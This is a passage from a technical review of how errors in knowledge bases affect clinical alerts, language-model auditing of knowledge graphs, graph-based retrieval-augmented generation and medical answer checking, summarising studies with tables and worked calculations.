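The alert followed its rule correctly throughout. It made a closed-world assumption, treating any patient without code 40 as not taking amiodarone. This worked until the code changed, and afterwards the program had no contradiction or error to report. A test using a patient with the old code would still have passed. Doctors could not easily notice the problem either, because they also see no reminder when none is needed.

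Unnecessary alerts are much easier to notice. In 2012, a drug classification service that the same hospital used stopped classifying any drugs as antiplatelets, the group that includes aspirin. Another alert then prompted doctors to prescribe antiplatelets to heart patients who were already taking them. The error produced about 69,600 extra alerts in 19 days, and users began complaining almost immediately.

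Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' information systems. Twenty-seven had seen alerts or similar tools malfunction, and 18 said that changes to codes or data fields had contributed. Reports from users were the most common way of finding malfunctions (24 of the 29), but users are less likely to report alerts that fail to appear. The sample was small and not representative, but Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, also found that updates to codes caused problems across different organisations and record systems.

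A rule can also fail because someone adds a new entry to the knowledge base. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which software mishandled the way a patient takes a drug. In one, an alert reminded doctors to offer treatment to smokers who were not already receiving any. Its list of treatments included every product containing varenicline, which at first was sold only as a pill for quitting smoking. In 2021, US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes, and the spray was added to the list automatically. The alert then stopped appearing for smokers who used the spray, even if they had no treatment for smoking. One of the researchers discovered this only because he saw a Facebook advertisement for the spray and checked the list.

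Most of the other eight cases involved design mistakes rather than outdated information, but they show the same difference in how people find faults. One alert wrongly recommended blood tests for patients using cyclosporine eye drops, and doctors pointed out the mistake in comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!"

Hospitals can look for silent failures by tracking how often each alert appears. After the amiodarone discovery, Wright's team plotted the daily totals for all 201 active alerts. They found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had failed for 850 days because someone had accidentally edited its rule. That failure stood out because the total had dropped suddenly. A slow decline like amiodarone's is harder to see, so it also helps to monitor the knowledge base for changes. The 2022 study recommends automatically notifying the people who maintain the alerts whenever a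 new form of an existing drug enters the database.

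## Language models as auditors of knowledge bases

Human judges are slow, and constraints catch only statements that break a rule. A language model can assess what a statement means at very little cost. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) puts the cost of auditing 1,000 laboratory test records at $3–9, while one expert's judgement of a single fact costs about $5.71. But models make many mistakes, so researchers have looked for ways to use their judgements without relying on them.

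### How a model judges a triple

A program first turns the triple into a sentence, because stored names such as "isMarriedTo" or "Alexander_III_of_Russia" make poor search terms. A language model usually writes the sentence. *SWORD* (2026), which tests models on distorted Wikidata facts, uses a prompt that requests one sentence "without adding or modifying any facts". If the relation's name is ambiguous, the sentence may make a different claim from the triple. The choice of language also matters. *SWORD* reports that models are inconsistent across languages in rejecting false statements.

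The simplest method is to ask the model whether the sentence is true and let it answer from memory, perhaps after showing it a few solved examples. The alternative is to give it evidence from the web. Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation*, do this as follows:

1. A model writes up to ten questions about the sentence, and a ranking program picks the three most relevant.
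2. The program sends the sentence and the three questions to Google and collects up to 100 pages for each.
3. It removes pages from the knowledge base's own source, such as Wikipedia for a DBpedia fact.
4. It picks the ten most relevant pages, cuts them into short passages and gives the model passages to read with the sentence.

An auditor can also combine several models. In the same study, four models vote on each fact, three votes decide it, and another model breaks any tie.

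### The FactCheck benchmark

Shami and colleagues tested these methods on FactCheck, a benchmark of 13,530 facts with more than two million web documents. It contains 2,800 facts from FactBench, which includes deliberate errors, and the human-judged YAGO and DBpedia samples described earlier. The five models date from 2023 and 2024, and all are small by current standards.

The table shows how well the models identified false facts. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines precision (the share of rejected facts that are false) with recall (the share of false facts that the model rejects). The last row shows the score for rejecting every fact, calculated from the share of false facts in each dataset.

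| F1 for false facts | FactBench, memory | FactBench, web | YAGO, memory | YAGO, web | DBpedia, memory | DBpedia, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
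| Vote of the first four, GPT-4o mini breaking ties | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Rejecting every fact | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Giving the models web pages helped a lot on FactBench but little on DBpedia, where the errors are real. It also lowered Gemma's score for recognising true DBpedia facts from 0.85 to 0.79. Solved examples had similarly uneven effects. On FactBench they raised Mistral's score for true facts from 0.68 to 0.81, but on DBpedia they lowered GPT-4o mini's from 0.56 to 0.36. Voting among models reduced the risk of relying on a bad one but rarely beat the best one.

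The YAGO scores are so low because only about 11 of its 1,386 facts are false, and even a fairly good model will wrongly reject more true facts than that. Mistral with web pages had the best score for true facts, 0.96, but its two scores imply that it rejected roughly 100 true facts and caught about one of the false ones. An editor who checked the facts it rejected would waste almost all of the effort. A model therefore has to be more accurate to be useful on a knowledge base with fewer errors.

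Using web evidence also takes longer. The models judged a fact in 0.2 to 0.4 seconds from memory and in 1.6 to 2.9 seconds with web passages, but collecting the pages took about six minutes per fact. A person supposedly needs 70 seconds per fact, though a program can collect pages for many facts at once.

### Newer models

Models have improved greatly since 2024, but tests of newer ones mostly measure how well they judge whether a text supports a triple, not whether the triple is true. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with three people on 1,000 triples that a program had extracted from climate papers. Gemini agreed with the majority of the people 97.7% of the time. Chance alone would have produced about 89% agreement, so most of the triples must have had the same answer. Cohen's kappa,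 which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement). Gemini agreed with each person about as well as the people agreed with each other.

In *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) used much stronger models to check a benchmark's answer key. They had Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-4.1 extract facts from documents, and counted any fact that disagreed with the key as an error. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then examined samples of these errors. These two models judged that 20.5% of Qwen's supposed errors and 15.8% of GPT-4.1's were facts that the document supported but the key omitted. Where the key and the extraction linked a name to different entities, they judged the key wrong in about 65% of cases for Qwen and 63% for GPT-4.1. GPT-6 Astra gave similar figures.

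No person checked these verdicts, so they do not show how accurate the new models are. If the verdicts are right, though, some older benchmarks penalise models for correct answers. None of these tests repeats FactCheck's task of finding the real errors in YAGO or DBpedia, so it is still unclear how far newer models have closed that gap.

### Why counting a model's verdicts is not enough

An auditor might hope that a model's mistakes cancel out, so that the share of facts it accepts is close to the true accuracy. Marchesin and colleagues tested this with four models. Let μ be the true accuracy, a the share of true facts that the model accepts, and r the share of false facts that it rejects. The model's estimate is then

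μ × a + (1 − μ) × (1 − r)

DeepSeek-V3 accepted 52% of the true facts in the DBpedia sample and rejected 82% of the false ones. Its estimate of the sample's accuracy was therefore 0.85 × 0.52 + 0.15 × 0.18, or about 0.47, which is 45% below the true accuracy of 0.85. Judging more facts would not have reduced this error, because it does not come from sampling. GPT-4o did no better on DBpedia.

A model can also estimate a knowledge base's accuracy closely while misjudging many individual facts. Llama 3.1 8B estimated NELL's accuracy at 0.88, close to the true 0.91. But it rejected about 150 true facts and accepted about 90 false ones, and the two kinds of mistake partly cancelled out.

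An auditor who knew a and r could solve the formula for μ. But these rates vary between knowledge bases, and measuring them requires facts that people have already judged. Using DeepSeek's rates from NELL to correct its DBpedia estimate would give an accuracy of about 0.25, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected estimate.

### Using votes only to group the facts

Marchesin and colleagues instead use the models only to help choose which facts people check. The four models judge every fact from memory. A program averages their votes for each entity and uses the averages to divide the entities into at most ten groups. It then draws facts from each group in proportion to the group's size, using the two-stage cluster sampling described earlier.

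Suppose the votes divide 1,000 facts into 800 that look sound and 200 that look doubtful. If 95% of the sound-looking facts and 45% of the doubtful ones are true, the overall accuracy is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.85

The auditor does not know the 95% and 45% in advance and estimates them from the human checkers' verdicts. Grouping the facts reduces the number of checks needed because an ordinary sample may by chance contain too many or too few doubtful facts, while a grouped sample always contains the same proportion of them as the knowledge base. With simple random sampling inside each group, a margin of error of 5 percentage points would require checking about 135 facts instead of 196.

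The sampling stays unbiased because every fact has the same chance of selection, regardless of the models' votes, and the calculation uses only people's verdicts. Bad votes produce mixed groups, which save no work but do not bias the estimate. When Marchesin and colleagues replaced the votes with random ones, the DBpedia audit required an average of 222 facts, compared with 224 without any groups.

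On the three smaller datasets, the method cut annotation time by 11% to 54% compared with ordinary cluster sampling and grouping entities by their number of facts. The NELL audit fell from 1.45 hours to 0.67, but the DBpedia audit fell only from 2.57 to 2.24, because the models' votes were a poor guide to which DBpedia entities had errors. Grouping the entities perfectly would have cut the DBpedia audit to 0.52 hours, so better models could save much more time. The models' fees for DBpedia were $7, compared with $3,340 for the human annotators.

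Running four large models on every fact in a big knowledge base would be expensive. For three versions of YAGO with 20 million facts each, the large models judged only 50,000 facts per version, for $34, and small models trained to imitate them judged the rest. This saved 8% to 15% of the annotation time. The errors in these versions were artificial, so the savings may differ for real ones.

### Spending a limited review budget

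After estimating a knowledge base's accuracy, editors who want to remove errors still have to choose which facts or entities to review. Reviewing an entity can seem efficient because correcting it may repair every fact that uses it. A natural rule is to multiply the probability that an entity is wrong by the number of facts linked to it, and start with the highest score.

Lin and colleagues show why correcting only the entity in a recorded fact can fail. Suppose a program reads about the singer Freddie Mercury, who was born in Zanzibar, and records (Mercury the planet, place of death, Zanzibar). If an editor replaces the planet with the singer, the fact is still false because the relation should be place of birth.

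Their example has two entities, each used in one fact and equally expensive to review:

| | Probability that the entity is wrong | What else is wrong in that case | Errors that correcting the entity removes, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity A | 0.6 | The relation | 0 |
| Entity B | 0.4 | Nothing | 0.4 |

The rule ranks A above B, although correcting A alone never repairs its fact. A better score is the probability that the review will fix everything wrong with the fact. A planner can estimate this by modelling the errors jointly or, more simply, by multiplying the probability that the entity is wrong by the probability that the rest of the fact is right. The simpler method scores A at 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and B at 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. This correctly ranks B above A, although A's score is still too high because its errors always occur together.

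They compared these approaches on graphs that Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-4.1 had extracted from about 500 documents. The budget was 20% of the cost of reviewing every fact, and the graphs started with about 5,750 and 6,640 errors. These are the numbers left afterwards:

| How the planner chooses | Qwen graph | GPT-4.1 graph |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews individual facts only | 4,057 | 4,908 |
| Error probability × number of linked facts | 4,251 | 5,137 |
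| Probability of a complete repair, errors treated as independent | 3,987 | 4,827 |
| Probability of a complete repair, errors modelled jointly | 4,005 | 4,845 |

Across these documents and a second set of 500, ranking by error probability times the number of linked facts left 3.98 to 4.74 percentage points more of the original errors in place than joint planning did. It was also 2.52 to 3.45 points worse than reviewing facts individually and ignoring shared entities. The ranking rule goes wrong when an error involves more than one faulty part, as 28–29% of errors did in the graphs used for development.

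The repairs were simulated, and each review corrected everything it covered. The program also counted a deleted fact as a repair. In one test, when a model's check was added, the number of errors removed rose from 1,658 to 1,685, but the number corrected fell from 345 to 288. Deleting false facts makes a knowledge base more accurate, but it doesn't add the true facts that should have replaced them.

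More than half the facts in these graphs were wrong, far more than in a curated knowledge base. With a review budget of 10%, about 98% of the facts the program chose for individual review were already errors, so a better model could hardly improve the choice. When Lin and colleagues removed wrong facts until 80% of the remaining facts were correct, an extra model check became more useful. In GPT-4.1's graph, the check removed 56 additional errors, up from 9 before the cleanup. Editors of curated resources may therefore gain more from good error predictions than the main results suggest.

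### Errors that the model and the knowledge base share

Suppose a Wikipedia article gives the wrong birthplace for a footballer. DBpedia's programs copy the mistake, and a language model learns it from the same article. If an auditor uses the model to check the DBpedia triple, the model will probably mark it correct. Shami and colleagues remove Wikipedia pages from their search results to avoid this problem, but they cannot remove what the model has already learned from Wikipedia, and other sites may have copied the article.

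Voting doesn't solve the problem if all the models learned from the same text. The evidence on how much their mistakes overlap is mixed. Shami and colleagues found that the models they used shared much of their knowledge and many of their errors, and suspected that giving the models the same web pages made them more alike. Marchesin and colleagues, using mostly different models, found limited overlap.

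Hiding entity names is one way to test whether a language model is relying on benchmark facts it learned in training. In *BLADE*, Shihab, Tamanna and colleagues (2026) use a language model's judgements to help predict missing facts. For some tests, they replaced entity names with meaningless labels or removed the entities' descriptions, but they still could not rule out that the model had learned the facts in training.

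Circularity can also arise when the knowledge base is used to check the model. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) built a dataset of 432,562 facts by having a DeepSeek model propose them and keeping only those that Wikidata confirmed. This filter would keep a false statement the model had learned if Wikidata also contained it, and would discard a true fact missing from Wikidata. FactBench has a similar weakness. Its "true" facts come from DBpedia and another knowledge base, Freebase, so a model that correctly rejects one of their errors is marked wrong.

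Language models now generate some knowledge bases directly. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) generated 38.4 million triples with OpenAI models for about $7,000. In a sample of 1,000 entities, 36.8% were not in Wikidata, so an auditor could not use Wikidata to check them. If the auditor asked a related model instead, agreement might only show that both models had learned the same thing.

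None of these studies measured how many errors go unnoticed for this reason. Shared errors probably explain only part of the poor results on DBpedia. They would make a model accept false facts, but DeepSeek-V3's larger problem there was rejecting true ones. DBpedia's facts also cover 1,092 relations, compared with ten in FactBench, so many of the facts may have been unfamiliar or badly worded.

### Dividing the work between people and models

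Tsaneva, Dessì and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge graph validation by integrating LLMs and human-in-the-loop*, compared nine ways of combining people, language models and an existing checking program. They used 3,600 triples from a graph of claims in computer science papers, and simulated the human reviewer by picking one of three experts' earlier verdicts at random. They then repeated the comparison on 600 of the triples with four newly recruited PhD researchers. The table gives F1 scores for five of the arrangements, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the language model:

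| Who decides | Human judgements per 3,600 triples | Simulated reviewer | Recruited reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing program | 0 | 77% | 75% |
| Claude | 0 | 71% | 69% |
| People | 3,600 | 87% | 64% (estimated) |
| Program, with Claude deciding uncertain cases | 0 | 80% | 79% |
| Program and Claude, with people settling their disagreements | 444 | 82% | 79% |

In the simulation, having people review only the disagreements raised the score from 77% to 82% with about an eighth of the work of a full human review. But the simulation overstates how well people do, because the same three experts' votes also decided the correct answers. With recruited reviewers, this approach did no better than letting Claude decide. Results were similar with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, where adding people raised the score by at most one point.

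The recruited reviewers were less experienced than the original experts, and many of the claims, such as whether one method "outperforms" another, have no clear answer. Some disagreements may come from the knowledge base itself. In the audit of laboratory tests, the definitions of "simple measurement" and "visual observation" were so ambiguous that they divided the models and the expert curator. In such cases, rewriting the definition may be more useful than asking another reviewer to apply it.

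If people review only the disagreements, they also never see the false facts that both the program and the model accept. Grouped sampling avoids this by having people check some facts from every group, including those that all the models accepted.

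## Answers built on wrong or missing facts

Grounding is the most direct of the four uses, because the program puts whatever it retrieves from the knowledge base straight into the model's prompt. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A wrong answer may come from a fault in the knowledge base or from the system that reads it.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user asks who is mayor of the city where Lionel Messi was born. A typical system works like this:

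1. It links the name "Lionel Messi" to an entry in the knowledge base.
2. It retrieves triples that look relevant. Here it needs one that gives his birthplace as Rosario and another that names Rosario's mayor.
3. It writes the triples out as text and adds them to the user's question.
4. The language model reads all this and writes an answer.

| Step | Possible fault in the knowledge base | Possible fault in the system |
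|---|---|---|
| Linking | Messi has two entries, each with half the facts | The program picks a film about Messi |
| Retrieving | The birthplace is wrong or missing | The birthplace is there, but the program does not find it |
| Writing out | A former mayor has no end date | The program leaves the end date out |
| Answering | | The model misreads the triples |

Retrieval faults can look like gaps in the knowledge base. In an example from *NGDBench* (2026), a model was asked what follows a certain step in a computer-monitoring procedure. The graph contained four answers, but the program retrieved only a few related triples, and the model answered that nothing followed.

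The third step matters because small omissions can change a triple's meaning. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) tests retrieval on graphs with deliberate faults, one of which removes dates and places from a triple but keeps the main relation. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) compares seven ways of writing out Wikidata triples, two of which give relations only as codes, such as P17 for "country". On questions that needed one fact, the formats with readable names did better, and the best and worst formats differed by 0.234 in F1, which here measures how well the model's answers match the correct ones.

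### Wikidata's search service

Wikidata's plain-language search comes from the Wikidata Embedding Project, which Wikimedia Deutschland runs with the companies Jina AI and DataStax. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The service compares the embedding of a question with those of Wikidata's entries and returns the closest matches. Developers could already search Wikidata by keyword or with SPARQL queries, but SPARQL required them to know the right property codes. AI models can reach the service through a common protocol called the Model Context Protocol.

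This makes the first two steps much easier, but it does not make the retrieved statements more accurate. A false statement about Messi's birthplace matches the question as closely as a true one. A similarity search also returns its nearest matches when Wikidata has no answer, so the application has to judge whether they answer the question. Embeddings can also be out of date after Wikidata is edited. An application can reduce this problem by using the search only to find the right entry, then reading the current statements from Wikidata.

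### How errors compound

Many questions need several facts in a row. Six, Dufraisse and de Chalendar (2025), in *DAGR*, give the example of asking when the team that Michael's best friend supports last won the championship. The system has to find the friend, then the team, then the date. If each triple is right with probability 1 − e, and errors are independent, a chain of k triples is right with probability

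(1 − e)^k

If 95% of triples are accurate, the chance that all three in a chain are correct is 0.95³, or about 86%. At 85%, the accuracy of the DBpedia sample described earlier, the chance is only 61%. Retrieval failures also reduce the chance of success. If the triples are 95% accurate but the program finds each one only 90% of the time, the chance of a complete and correct chain is (0.95 × 0.9)³, or about 63%.

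Errors are often not independent. If one import program supplied all three triples, they may all be right or all be wrong, in which case the chain would be right 95% of the time. Dependence can also make the chain less reliable than the formula suggests, but only slightly. Three triples that are each wrong 5% of the time spoil at most 15% of chains, which happens when their errors never overlap, so at least 85% of chains are right.

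A more serious problem is that the facts in a chain may be much less accurate than average, as with programming languages in DBpedia.

A wrong triple also does not always lead to a wrong answer. If Wikidata gave Messi's birthplace as Buenos Aires, the system would name the wrong mayor, but it would still get his country of birth right.

Systems can limit how far an early mistake spreads. DAGR splits a question into smaller ones and uses each answer to help search for the next. But it leaves those answers out of the final prompt, because a single earlier error can force the model into a wrong conclusion. An early error can still send later searches to the wrong part of the graph.

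In Canedo's tests, F1 fell from 0.82 on one-step questions to 0.57, 0.31 and 0.21 on questions with two, three and four steps. Errors compounding across steps probably explain only part of this drop. The longer questions came from a different benchmark, and the triples supplied with them contained the answer in only 16 of 43 cases, compared with 76 of 82 for the shorter ones.

### Deleting facts to see what happens

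Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*, deleted triples from Freebase and measured how well three systems could still answer questions. They either deleted triples at random or broke one of the shortest paths between the entity in the question and the answer, by removing a single triple from it. These are the results for WebQSP, a set of mostly simple questions. Accuracy is the share of correct answers that appeared in the response:

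| Condition | RoG | ToG | G-Retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 76.8% | 44.2% | 53.4% |
| 5% of triples deleted at random | 75.6% | 43.7% | 52.3% |
| 20% of triples deleted at random | 72.2% | 41.6% | 50.9% |
| One path broken for each question | 65.4% | 38.3% | 49.4% |
| No graph | 50.5% | 34.6% | 29.7% |

Even a damaged graph was much better than none. Randomly deleting 20% of the triples meant that the systems lost between 11% and 27% of the accuracy they had gained from the graph. Breaking one path to the answer did more harm, although other paths often remained. For example, after the researchers deleted the triple giving Justin Bieber's nationality as Canadian, the graph still placed his birthplace, London, in Canada. Asked for his country of birth, RoG answered "London" and G-Retriever answered "Ontario".

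Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *MissDiag* that the location of a gap matters more than its size. They removed about 30% of the triples supplied with each of 1,050 questions and compared 13 systems. Removing the triples closest to the answer lowered F1 by 10 to 21 points (out of 100) in every system, while removing triples at random lowered it by 2 to 12. Removing triples around the entity in the question while keeping those that touched the answer made little difference to most systems, though one older system without a language model improved by 24 points. For the four plain language models, removing the triples closest to the answer lowered F1 by an average of 14 points on questions with one answer and 30 on questions with several. A knowledge base's overall coverage is therefore a poor guide to how well a system will answer a particular question.

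These deletions can make a question impossible to answer from the graph, so a wrong answer does not necessarily mean that the system reasoned badly. *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by deleting only facts that the system could work out from others. The researchers built the test in four stages:

1. A program searched three graphs for rules, such as "if X has parent Z, and Z has child Y, then X and Y are siblings".
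2. The researchers deleted facts that these rules could restore, and kept the facts needed to apply the rules.
3. GPT-4 wrote a question about each deleted fact.
4. The researchers replaced the names of entities with random numbers, so that a model could not answer from memory.

All six main systems found the deleted answers much less often than when the graph was complete. A seventh, GoG, asks the language model to fill gaps from memory. On a graph of family relationships, GoG named the person in the deleted fact for about 58% of questions with the complete graph and 16% with the incomplete one. On a part of Freebase, the share fell from about 26% to 5%. On the family graph, the share of questions for which GoG gave at least one correct answer fell only from 60% to 58%, because someone whose link to one brother was deleted often had other brothers still in the graph.

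When the researchers put the entities' names back, scores rose substantially, so ordinary tests partly measure what models have memorized. A model can fill a gap correctly from memory, but the user then has no source to check. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) therefore scores each restored triple both on whether it matches the deleted one and on whether a source passage supports it.

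About 70% of the failures happened because the system did not retrieve any path that supported the answer. In the other 30%, it had the right path but still gave a wrong answer. For example, one system had a triple linking Ian Holm to his spouse, Penelope Wilton, but answered "Marriage" when asked who his spouse was. *Mindful-RAG* (2024), an earlier study of WebQSP, attributed most failures to the model's reasoning instead, but it did not delete any facts, so retrieval was probably easier.

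The test is somewhat harsh because a rule could qualify even if its conclusion appeared in the graph in only 30% of the cases where its conditions held. One question requires a system to infer the currency of *Annie Hall*'s budget from the film's country, a place in that country, and the currency used for that place's economic statistics. A cautious system might reasonably refuse to answer. But GPT-4o answered at least 90% of the questions when the researchers gave it the relevant facts and rules.

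The systems mostly used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are now very old. Newer models can search a graph repeatedly instead of retrieving from it once. *GR-Agent*, a later system from the same research group, works this way and outperformed other systems that were not specially trained on the graph.

### When the supplied facts conflict with memory

A language model can adopt a false fact from a source even when it would have answered correctly without it. In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou gave six models, including GPT-4o, more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, along with passages containing altered answers. Models that had answered correctly on their own adopted the false answer more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the false value was far from the truth, and more often when they had been less confident in their own answer. The small,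 plausible errors that they were most likely to adopt are also the ones that a constraint is least likely to catch.

Turning false text into a graph can make the problem worse. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on questions it answered with 96% accuracy from memory. With false documents in the prompt, its accuracy fell to 71%. When a program first turned the same documents into a graph, accuracy was 11% with a similar prompt and 35% with the best prompt, possibly because short triples lack the context that makes a false passage look suspicious. With a prompt that instructed it to rely on the documents, the model detected errors in 63% of cases but never gave the correct answer.

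Canedo tested newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 125 questions about Wikidata. Each prompt contained 50 relevant triples, the triples for a different question, or none. A strict prompt told the models to use only the supplied facts, while a permissive one let them use their own knowledge as well. The average F1 scores across six models were:

| Triples supplied | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt |
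|---|---|---|
| For the right question | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| For a different question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |

The 0.299 comes from a slightly different prompt, which asked the models to answer as well as they could. The strict and permissive scores are also not fully comparable, because the two prompts produced answers in different formats.

Canedo reports that models given the wrong triples and the strict prompt mostly declined to answer. With the permissive prompt, they answered from memory, scoring 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph but only 0.006 on the rest. A model that relies on a company's private records would have no such memory to use.

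The models also differed greatly. With the permissive prompt and the wrong triples, GPT-5 scored 0.387, slightly above its 0.334 with no triples, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.027.

The wrong triples in this experiment were mostly true facts about other subjects, so the results do not show how often GPT-5 would repeat a plausible false fact about the subject it was asked about. Canedo cites an earlier study in which deliberately chosen false triples cut RoG's F1 from 70% to 38%, but RoG uses a much older model than GPT-5.

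Sui, He and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, corrupted DBpedia in less targeted ways. They swapped the relations of two triples, replaced a relation with a wrong one, linked an entity to the wrong object, or deleted a triple. They asked models for paragraph-long answers to questions such as why Nixon resigned, and checked the individual claims against sources such as Wikipedia. The graph still reduced the number of false claims when part of it was corrupt. A long answer draws on many facts, so one false triple probably does less damage to it than to a one-word answer.

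### Removing doubtful facts first

Developers can try to filter out false triples before a model uses them. In *Less is More*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with graphs that language models had built from documents. They merged duplicate entities and had a model remove triples that looked wrong. The graphs shrank by about 40%, and answers improved with all four retrieval methods they tested. But much of what they removed was duplication, such as separate entries for "LLM" and "Large Language Models". Curated knowledge bases usually have fewer duplicates, so the same cleanup would probably improve answers less.

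Removing irrelevant triples may not help newer models much. Canedo kept the triples needed for the answer and replaced all the others with triples about unrelated subjects, and average F1 barely changed (from 0.579 to 0.583).

Filters also discard true facts. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) reports that YAGO's constraints remove about 28% of Wikidata's triples. No good estimate exists of how many of the removed triples are false. But if 5% of Wikidata's triples were false and the constraints removed every one, more than four fifths of the removed triples would be true.

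Losing true facts matters most for questions with several steps. Suppose 5% of triples are false, and a filter removes 80% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. The remaining triples are almost 99% accurate, but a three-step question now often lacks a fact it needs:

| | All three triples present and true | All present, at least one false | At least one missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 86% | 14% | 0% |
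| With the filter | 63% | 2% | 35% |

If the errors are independent and the graph was complete to begin with, the filter prevents most of the wrong chains but also breaks more than a quarter of the right ones. For a question about drug doses, that may be worthwhile if the model declines to answer when a fact is missing. If it guesses from its training data instead, the filter may replace a sourced answer with an unsourced one.

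The assumed filter is also better than some real ones, such as the language model described earlier that caught only about one of 11 false facts in YAGO. Other filters judge a triple by its neighbours in the graph, but Zhang (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs*, points out that triples are harder to judge this way when nearby links are missing. These filters are therefore likely to make more mistakes about obscure subjects, where a lost fact is also harder to replace.

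Some systems can recover lost facts from the original text. *A2RAG* (2026) describes a system that uses an automatically built graph to find relevant passages in the graph's source documents. When the researchers deleted parts of the graph at random, graph-only retrieval became much worse, while A2RAG's declined more slowly. The method works only if the system can still search the source documents, and it brings back any errors in them.

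## Checking a model's output against a knowledge base

A checker compares a model's finished answer with a knowledge base, whereas grounding gives the model facts before it answers. An error in the knowledge base can make the checker reject a true claim (a false rejection) or pass a false one (a false acceptance). How often this happens depends on the accuracy of both the model and the knowledge base.

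### How FAITH scores an answer

FAITH, the medical checker described in the first section, uses the 2025AA release of the UMLS, which has more than 23 million relationships among 3.4 million concepts. Zhou and colleagues designed it to work in four steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the medical terms in an answer, then the relationships that the answer claims between them. Its instructions include five examples by clinicians and tell it to reread its own list with suspicion, in case it has invented a claim.
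2. The program looks up each term in the UMLS, so that "haemoptysis" and "hemoptysis" (coughing up blood) lead to the same concept.
3. It finds the shortest path between the two concepts in each claim.
4. It scores each path and averages the scores over the whole answer.

The score is higher if the links on the path resemble the claimed relation, and lower if the path is long or runs through very general concepts. For a path with one concept in the middle, it is

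S / (e^(100 × P) / u₁ + 1 / u₂)

The program uses embeddings to measure S, the average similarity between the names of the links and the name of the claimed relation. P is the PageRank of the middle concept, a measure of how central it is in the graph. u₁ and u₂ measure how closely each type of link is associated with the claimed relation. If a single link joins the two concepts, the score is S × u.

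Suppose S is 0.8 and every u is 1. A direct link then scores 0.8. A path through an obscure concept, with P close to zero, scores 0.8 / 2 = 0.4. A path through a very general concept, such as "disease", with a P of 0.01, scores 0.8 / 3.72, or about 0.22. The lower score is reasonable because "disease" connects almost any two illnesses, so a path through it is poor evidence for a claim.

S also has to distinguish "indication" from "contraindication", which may be a weakness because embeddings often represent opposites with similar vectors. A claim that a drug treats a condition could then score fairly well even when the UMLS records that doctors should avoid the drug for that condition.

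### Comparing FAITH with clinicians

Zhou and colleagues asked 20 UK clinicians to rate answers to 16 medical questions. The answers came from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 or the official answer key, and at least two clinicians rated each one. FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with the clinicians' ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.081 for BLEU-4, an older measure that counts phrases shared with a reference answer. Because the test had at most 48 different answers, the true correlation for FAITH could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.8.

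When the clinicians gave an answer less than full marks for factuality, they also marked its most incorrect claim. FAITH did less well at finding these claims, with a precision of 0.65, a recall of 0.59 and an F1 score of 0.62. But the claim they chose was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims in 83.6% of the answers. FAITH may therefore be more useful for showing a human reviewer which claims to check than for identifying the false claim on its own.

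Developers can still use the scores to withhold whole answers. When Zhou and colleagues withheld GPT-4o's lowest-scoring answers to a set of medical exam questions, the accuracy of the remaining answers rose. It rose less when they withheld the answers for which the model's own confidence was lowest.

The researchers damaged their copy of the UMLS in three ways to test how much FAITH depends on it. Deleting 20% of the concepts made FAITH perform worse, and so did adding 20% more links at random. They do not report the same harm from deleting 20% of the links, perhaps because the average concept has about 14 links and FAITH can often find another path. Losing concepts is more serious because FAITH needs both of a claim's concepts to score it. If each concept has an 80% chance of remaining, FAITH can score only 0.8², or 64%, of the claims it could score before.

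### Screening for harmful medical content

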